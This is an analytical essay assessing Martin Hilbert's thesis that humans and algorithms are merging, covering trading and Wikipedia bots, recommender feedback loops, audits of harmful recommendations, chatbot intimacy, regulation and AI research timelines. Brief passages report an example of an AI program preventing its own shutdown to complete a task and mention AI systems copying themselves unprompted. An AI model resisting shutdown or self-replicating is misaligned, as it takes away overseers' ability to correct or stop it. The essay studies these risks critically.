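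| | Coarse class | Fine class within it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2007 | 2.86 bits | 0 | 2.86 bits |
| November–December 2017 | 1.72 bits | 2.18 bits | 3.90 bits |

Hilbert and Darmon trace this to people's habit of preferring round prices. A bank trader told them that the fifth decimal place was not worth a phone call. Programs don't share this preference and can profit from it. When a person offers to sell at a price ending in 0, a program can undercut the offer with a price ending in 9, and other programs then try to undercut that one.

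The explanation is plausible, but the statistics cannot confirm it. Hilbert and Darmon tried three different curves for the growth of algorithmic trading and got similar results, which they take as a sign of robustness. The similarity also means that almost anything that rose steadily between 2007 and 2017 would have fitted. They acknowledge that they found a correlation and cannot rule out another cause.

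Greater uncertainty about the next spread does not necessarily make a market less stable. In *Fast Trading and the Virtue of Entropy*, Corsetti, Lafarguette and Mehl (2019) studied currency trades executed within 200 milliseconds. According to a VoxEU article on the subject, fast traders scatter their quotes, which leaves the market without a single price to converge on, making one-sided rushes less likely.

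The parallel study has better data on the algorithms, because Wikipedia records which account made each edit. Hilbert and Darmon (2020), in *Large-Scale Communication is More Complex and Unpredictable with Automated Bots*, analysed 9,000 edits to each of 502 heavily revised articles, recording how much text each edit added or removed. Bots made 3.4 per cent of the edits on average. A higher share of bots went with more complexity and more uncertainty, although Hilbert and Darmon had expected bots to make editing more predictable, since a bot that reverses vandalism does so reliably and within seconds. The share of bots was the strongest predictor of uncertainty they tested, but this too was a correlation, and all their variables together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in uncertainty.

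Both results suggest that studying a mixed system's programs alone is not enough to predict how the system will behave, since individually predictable programs went with a less predictable whole. This is a good reason to study people and algorithms together. But neither study tracked how people responded to the algorithms and how the algorithms then changed in turn. The data could look the same if algorithms affected people but people did not affect the algorithms.

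### Co-evolution as a feedback loop

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines co-evolution as a process in which humans and algorithms continuously influence each other. Its main example is the recommender, a program that suggests what to watch, buy or read. People's choices train the recommender, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices train the next version.

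Suppose a music service begins by suggesting jazz and folk equally often to a listener who accepts 55 per cent of the jazz suggestions and 45 per cent of the folk ones. In the first week, 55 per cent of what the listener plays is jazz. The service retrains on those plays and makes 55 per cent of its suggestions jazz, which raises the share of jazz played in the second week to 60 per cent. If this continues, the share reaches 73 per cent in the fifth week and 88 per cent in the tenth, even though the listener's slight preference for jazz has not changed. If hearing more jazz also made the listener like it more, the share would rise faster.

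How people and algorithms affect each other depends on the design of the system. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the process. They also describe a simulation in which software sent police to the districts with the most recorded crime. The added officers found more crime there, so the software sent still more, until its predictions no longer resembled the real distribution of crime. Giving less weight to crimes found in heavily policed districts corrected the problem.

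Evidence from real platforms usually covers only half of the loop. In an experiment at Twitter, some users saw posts chronologically and others saw a personalised selection. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream parties of the right gained more than those of the left. The experiment shows that an algorithm changes what people see, but it does not show how their reactions change the algorithm. Researchers would need to know what a platform recommended, how users responded and when it retrained its system on those responses to follow the whole loop. Platforms rarely release such data, and Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the loop.

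Work on mixed populations has a similar gap. Han and colleagues review experiments in which a few bots acting at random helped groups of people coordinate, and others in which players who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish ones. Simple programs can therefore strongly influence people. But a program with fixed behaviour does not adapt to them, so the influence goes only one way. Han and colleagues consider it an open question how such short experiments relate to long-term change in societies where people and programs both adapt.

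Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model the full loop mathematically. People pass errors to one another and pick up new ones from AI, which then retrains on what people say. If *e* is the average error in society and *q* the error in AI output, their values in the next period are:

*e*′ = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α*e* + μ*q*]

*q*′ = γ*q* + (1 − γ)*e*

Here μ is the share of information that people get from AI, α is how strongly sharing amplifies errors, δ is the fraction of error that checking or forgetting removes, and γ is the weight of older training data. Without filtering of AI content, errors die out only if (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is less than 1. With μ = 0.3 and α = 1.2, for example, errors grow if people remove 10 per cent of them each period and fade if they remove 15 per cent. Bos and Bosi also show that enough filtering can stabilise the loop. The model assumes mutual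 influence, so it cannot measure how strong that influence is in practice, but it shows why a small change in human behaviour could have a large effect.

### Dependence, mutual influence and irreversibility

The word "merger" implies that people depend on algorithms, that people and algorithms change each other, and that nobody can undo the arrangement. Hilbert bases his argument mainly on dependence. He told UC Davis that humans are "100 percent dependent on technology" and challenged doubters to turn off their phones for a year or to live without digital payments. They might survive, he said, but they would no longer be part of modern society.

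He is right that leaving would be very hard. But his test concerns digital technology in general, most of which is not AI, and much of the difficulty comes from everyone else having moved their dealings online. Dependence also does not make two things one system. If it did, people would already have merged with writing and electricity. A city cannot survive without its water supply, and Shi's example of the lost driver makes the same point about navigation systems.

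Mutual influence is a better reason to speak of one system, and the currency market provides a documented case. In March 2011 the trading platform EBS added a decimal place to its prices, mainly to attract high-frequency traders. People who traded by hand protested, and in September 2012 EBS partly reversed the change for most currency pairs by allowing only 0 or 5 as the last digit. Algorithms and people had each influenced the rules the other traded under, so anyone trying to explain prices on that platform would have to consider both. Recommender systems and their users probably influence each other in a similar way, though no one has measured how strong the full loop is. Such a system is still far from an evolutionary individual, which would require combined units of people and algorithms that reproduce and pass on their traits.

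Irreversibility has the least support. EBS took only eighteen months to withdraw part of a change it had made for algorithms, and by 2018 Wikipedia listed over 400 former bots alongside about 300 active ones. People can evidently remove particular programs and rewrite the rules for others. Removing algorithms from finance altogether would be much harder, and probably gets harder as trading floors close and fewer people know how to do the work by hand. Hilbert could reasonably argue that it is now too hard to go back, but he and his co-authors don't estimate how hard it would be. He has also urged people to "debug" their relationship with their algorithms, which assumes they can still change it.

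## What the argument implies for AI's effects on society

Hilbert expects AI to cause social harm even if it succeeds economically, because in his history of technology people welcome each wave for its opportunities and discover the damage later. His 2020 paper lists lost privacy, political polarisation, manipulation and addictive use among the harms of digital technology. In *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) call such downsides "expectedly inevitable" and note that complaints have grown louder after three decades of digital expansion.

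In their 2016 paper on evolution, Gillings and colleagues raised a more extreme possibility. They argued that AI could be dangerous even if the internet never becomes self-aware, as many warnings about AI assume it will. An AI system might act to preserve itself merely because it is good at choosing steps that complete its task. For example, a program told to keep a city's water pressure steady cannot do so after someone switches it off, so a capable enough program could take steps to prevent that. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals can lead to the same intermediate step. Gillings and colleagues added that such decisions could affect billions of computers and most of the world's infrastructure, perhaps irreversibly.

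This argument describes a possible route to disaster but does not establish how likely it is. It applies only to a system that plans ahead, can take its own shutdown into account and has some means of preventing it. Anti-lock brakes, one of Hilbert's examples of AI that people trust with their lives, meet none of these conditions. The AI systems that have since copied themselves without explicit prompting come closer to meeting them.

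Hilbert has also said that AI cannot give itself goals. Gautam, in *Unraveling the Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that humans set the goals and "are the ones ultimately responsible for the AI's behavior". This is compatible with the 2016 passage if "goals" means final goals. But the person who sets a final goal does not choose every step towards it, and may leave something out. Hilbert's example is an early YouTube recommender that maximised the time people spent watching. He said its designers could have told it to do so without making children addicted, but did not. He expects finding the right goals to occupy humankind for decades.

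### Hope and alarm in his public statements

Hilbert (2019) warned in the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio that people and AI were in a feedback loop that could become a spiral, since AI already thought better than people in many areas. He wrote that people would need enough awareness to guide their thinking machines, but that very few could yet guide their own thoughts.

In January 2024 he told another Chilean newspaper, La Tercera, that some twenty years earlier he and his colleagues had agreed over beer in Santiago on three rules for any future AI. It should not have access to the public internet, learn to program itself, or be available to children or to people without the necessary knowledge. Hilbert thought it was now too late to keep these rules. Companies had connected chatbots to the internet, ChatGPT wrote better code than his students, and Snapchat had given children a chatbot that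 offered dangerous advice to a tester posing as a child. "We messed up", he said. ChatGPT's ability to write code does not show that it had learned to program itself, so his evidence that the second rule had been broken was weaker than his evidence for the other two.

His main reason for hope, given in the same interview, is that humans may be more than their intelligence. He thinks that people, unlike machines, can be conscious without thinking or feeling anything in particular, and that this calm awareness helps them decide what they really want. He recommends meditation for this purpose. In December 2024 La Tercera headlined another interview with his remark that AI could help us be more human if we use it well.

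Between those interviews, he gave a keynote with "existential risks" in its title. According to UC Davis' *Professor Martin Hilbert's Keynote on AI's Revolution and the Path Forward*, he also spoke of productivity gains above 50 per cent on many intellectual tasks and urged his audience to make sure AI improves human well-being. Gautam reports that Hilbert had similar hopes for education, citing research in which students with a personal tutor improved by two standard deviations, roughly from a C minus to an A minus, and suggesting that ChatGPT be adapted to do similar work. The tutors in that research were human, however, and an AI tutor might not match their results.

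Hilbert has expressed both hope and alarm throughout, though his emphasis varies with the occasion. The title of a November 2025 interview describes AI as the social fabric in which we live, which is close to his merger claim and expresses neither hope nor alarm. It makes sense that he has expressed both, because his two arguments point to different futures. Innovation theory predicts damage that institutions eventually repair, while the evolutionary argument allows that the older partner could permanently lose its independence. Past waves of technology cannot show which is more likely, because nobody would be here to study a wave that had destroyed humanity.

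### How often recommendations are harmful

Hilbert's most detailed evidence of risk concerns recommender systems. He and six co-authors collected 151 audits from 33 studies, nearly all published between 2018 and 2023. In many audits, researchers started from a video or search term, recorded what the platform suggested and counted how much of it was potentially harmful. YouTube accounts for 86 of the audits. Misinformation is the most common subject, with 67 audits, and the others cover political radicalisation, harm to children, discrimination and mental health. The team sorted the results into "good", "bad" and neutral, using crude labels to avoid a false sense of precision.

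On average, 10.1 per cent of the recommendations in an audit were bad. The median was lower, at 5.9 per cent, because a few extreme results raised the average. The highest, 94.9 per cent, came from a 2016 study of YouTube Kids that started from videos already unsuitable for children. Without the three most extreme audits, the average was 8.9 per cent.

The study's title refers to algorithmic recommendations in general, which is broader than these figures support. The team averaged across audits, so an audit of searches for conspiracy theories counts as much as one of ordinary viewing. Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems, and Hilbert and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their estimate too high.

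They nevertheless apply the rate to everyday viewing. Someone who spends 150 minutes a day on one-minute clips would see 10 to 15 bad ones, while someone who watches four-minute videos, half of them chosen by an algorithm, would see one or two. The team averages these cases to get about seven a day and notes that the average smoker has about six cigarettes. The comparison is not very informative, because every cigarette contains carcinogens, while many bad recommendations may do nothing.

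About a quarter of recommendations were good, in the audits that recorded them. The team also examined whether the starting point mattered:

| Starting content | Bad recommendations | Good recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Good | 3.3% | 37.5% |

The 3.3 per cent excludes four audits, all from one study, that followed YouTube's autoplay from popular children's channels. These may be the most important audits for parents. Including them raises the figure to 9.5 per cent, and the difference between good and bad starting points is then no longer statistically significant.

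Hilbert and colleagues conclude that algorithms pull users out of the "rabbit hole" of harmful content more often than they trap them in it, citing a comparison of 40 per cent with 11 per cent. But the 40 per cent describes users who started with good content and so had nothing to escape from. Users who started with bad content had a 14.6 per cent chance of a good recommendation and a 10.5 per cent chance of another bad one. These two figures are much closer, and they come from different sets of audits.

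In the audits, good and bad recommendations were not correlated. Some search engines returned about 25 per cent bad results and 3 per cent good ones, while others returned over 50 per cent good results and 2 per cent bad. The audits covered different topics, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results do not support the idea that a useful recommender has to be risky.

The study is a meta-analysis of exposure to risky content. It makes no claim about the harm that follows and cannot establish what caused a particular death, though a court may. Hilbert is less cautious in interviews. He told La Tercera that many children had died because of algorithms, and mentioned that he works as an independent expert in lawsuits against social media companies.

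### Chatbots that express intimacy

Hilbert and five undergraduates have audited 59 chatbots, starting with an early version of ChatGPT, for expressions of intimacy such as emotion and self-disclosure. According to UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, they found that the rates of these expressions "have been skyrocketing". The article gives neither the rates nor the method, so the size of the increase is unclear.

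*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also supports the direction of the trend. It finds that, over the study period, the chatbot presented itself as human-like increasingly often, and users increasingly treated it as a companion and disclosed more personal data, of more kinds. Conversations in which users followed the model's suggestions quadrupled.

Hilbert argues that chatbots have become more intimate because intimacy lets the AI collect more data. Companies benefit from data, but chatbots could also have become warmer because users prefer warm answers and developers train models on users' preferences. The audit, as UC Davis describes it, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

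Two randomised studies give better evidence that intimacy affects people. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people exchange personal messages with a partner. In the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The AI seems to have created more closeness by disclosing more about itself.

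Clear labels do not always protect users, although that condition suggests they would. In another UC Davis study, Jingwen Zhang used chatbots to encourage people to walk more. She told all the participants that they would be texting with a chatbot, but some still reported thinking it was a real person. The persuasive version got people to walk more than basic reminders did, so the same techniques can also be good for users.

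### What regulation can change

Hilbert's main proposal is a public agency that would regularly audit algorithms. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency in 2017, an "FDA for Algorithms" named after the US Food and Drug Administration, but he wanted some algorithms to need approval before release. A common objection is that nobody fully understands these systems. Hilbert and colleagues reply that health authorities can study the effects of Coca-Cola without knowing the recipe. Hilbert said in La Tercera that the state should penalise or shut down an algorithm that does harm.

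He and his co-authors justify the agency partly by comparing the risks of recommendations with those of food. US regulators accept defects such as mould or insects in about 7 per cent of food samples, close to the share of bad recommendations. But similar rates do not mean similar danger, because each rate depends on what inspectors count as a defect. The food system's regular tests and published limits are more useful as a model for procedure. Algorithms would be harder to test than food. A recommender shows different things to different users and changes with each update, so an agency would have to test it repeatedly, using many kinds of accounts.

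Hilbert told UC Davis that, just as 8-year-olds should not drive lorries, they should not talk to an AI that has abilities above PhD level and "is optimized for eliciting intimate relationships". Governments have begun to regulate children's use of technology. Australia has barred children under 16 from social media accounts since December 2025, and California has passed a law requiring device-makers to check users' ages. California also requires chatbot companies to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts, though its governor vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots could not cause harm.

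The comparison with cars supports design rules as well as age limits, since governments license drivers and also require cars to be safe. If the danger is that companies optimise chatbots for intimacy, a design rule would protect adults too, whereas an age limit leaves the product unchanged for everyone old enough to use it.

Hilbert's other remedy, conscious use, depends on individuals. In The Christian Science Monitor's *I trusted AI with daily decisions* (2026), he advises people to "get to know their own mind", because AI can amplify their existing ways of thinking. This is sensible advice, but his own account suggests that too few people can follow it for it to protect most of the public. He wrote in 2019 that very few people could guide their own thinking, and he told UC Davis that AI could dominate people without being much better than the best of them.

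His proposals remain coherent even if he is right that the merger is irreversible. People cannot protect themselves from unsafe food by giving up food, which is a reason to inspect it. Regulation can likewise change what a recommender maximises or what a chatbot may say to a child without removing either from society. Irreversibility matters more for his three old rules. A government can order a company to disconnect a model from the internet, but it cannot recall every copy of a model that anyone could download.

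### Whether past waves are still a guide

These remedies all depend on institutions having time to adapt, as they did in earlier waves. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give good reasons to think that history is still relevant. Where Hilbert looks to steam and electricity as precedents, they compare large AI models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all condense what many people know into a form that others can use. For example, a buyer can learn something about supply and demand from a market price without knowing how anyone made the product. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is likewise drawing on thousands of letters by earlier applicants.

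This view explains many effects of AI without treating it as an agent. Condensed information leaves things out, and people who rely on it can miss what matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Models may also make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data. Their owners may profit at the expense of the writers and artists whose work they use. Societies moderated the effects of earlier technologies with libel law, peer review, deposit insurance and financial regulators. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions took sustained effort to build, so this history does not justify waiting to act on AI.

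Their claim that large models are not agents is harder to defend now that some AI systems have copied themselves unprompted. But a society needs regulators and courts whether AI is an agent or an institution.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI's effects arrive. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, still has to test it on its own patients, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. A better model does little to shorten these steps. Their view is the closest of the three to the explanation of delay that Hilbert takes from Perez.

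The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much sharper break. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The strongest argument for this view is that earlier technologies did not do the research that improved them. Steam engines powered the factories that made more steam engines, but people still had to design better ones. If AI takes over that work, each generation of AI could shorten the wait for the next, and the length of past waves would be a poor guide to the length of this one.

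The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI already helps with parts of that research. Gautam reports that Hilbert cited randomised studies in which AI raised productivity on coding tasks by 55 per cent, even for senior professionals. Hilbert also described two Google models, one acting as doctor and the other as patient, that trained on each other's data and became better at diagnosis.

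More capable models may bring much larger gains in coding productivity, but writing code is only part of research. If coding took half the time needed for an advance, a 55 per cent gain in coding productivity would make the whole process about 1.2 times as fast, and even a tenfold gain would make it only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would still have to choose ideas, wait for experiments and interpret the results. This limit would disappear if AI took over those steps too. The time between having an idea and testing it in a working model is therefore better evidence of how much AI speeds up research than productivity on coding tasks.

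Even if faster research let laboratories produce new systems every few months, courts and schools might still change at their usual speed. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about research and Kapoor and colleagues about most of the economy. Hilbert's pattern of enthusiasm followed by harm would still hold, but the delay before institutions caught up would be more dangerous than it was with cars, because AI could be improving itself in the meantime. Only 15 US states required a driving test in 1930, decades after cars first appeared.
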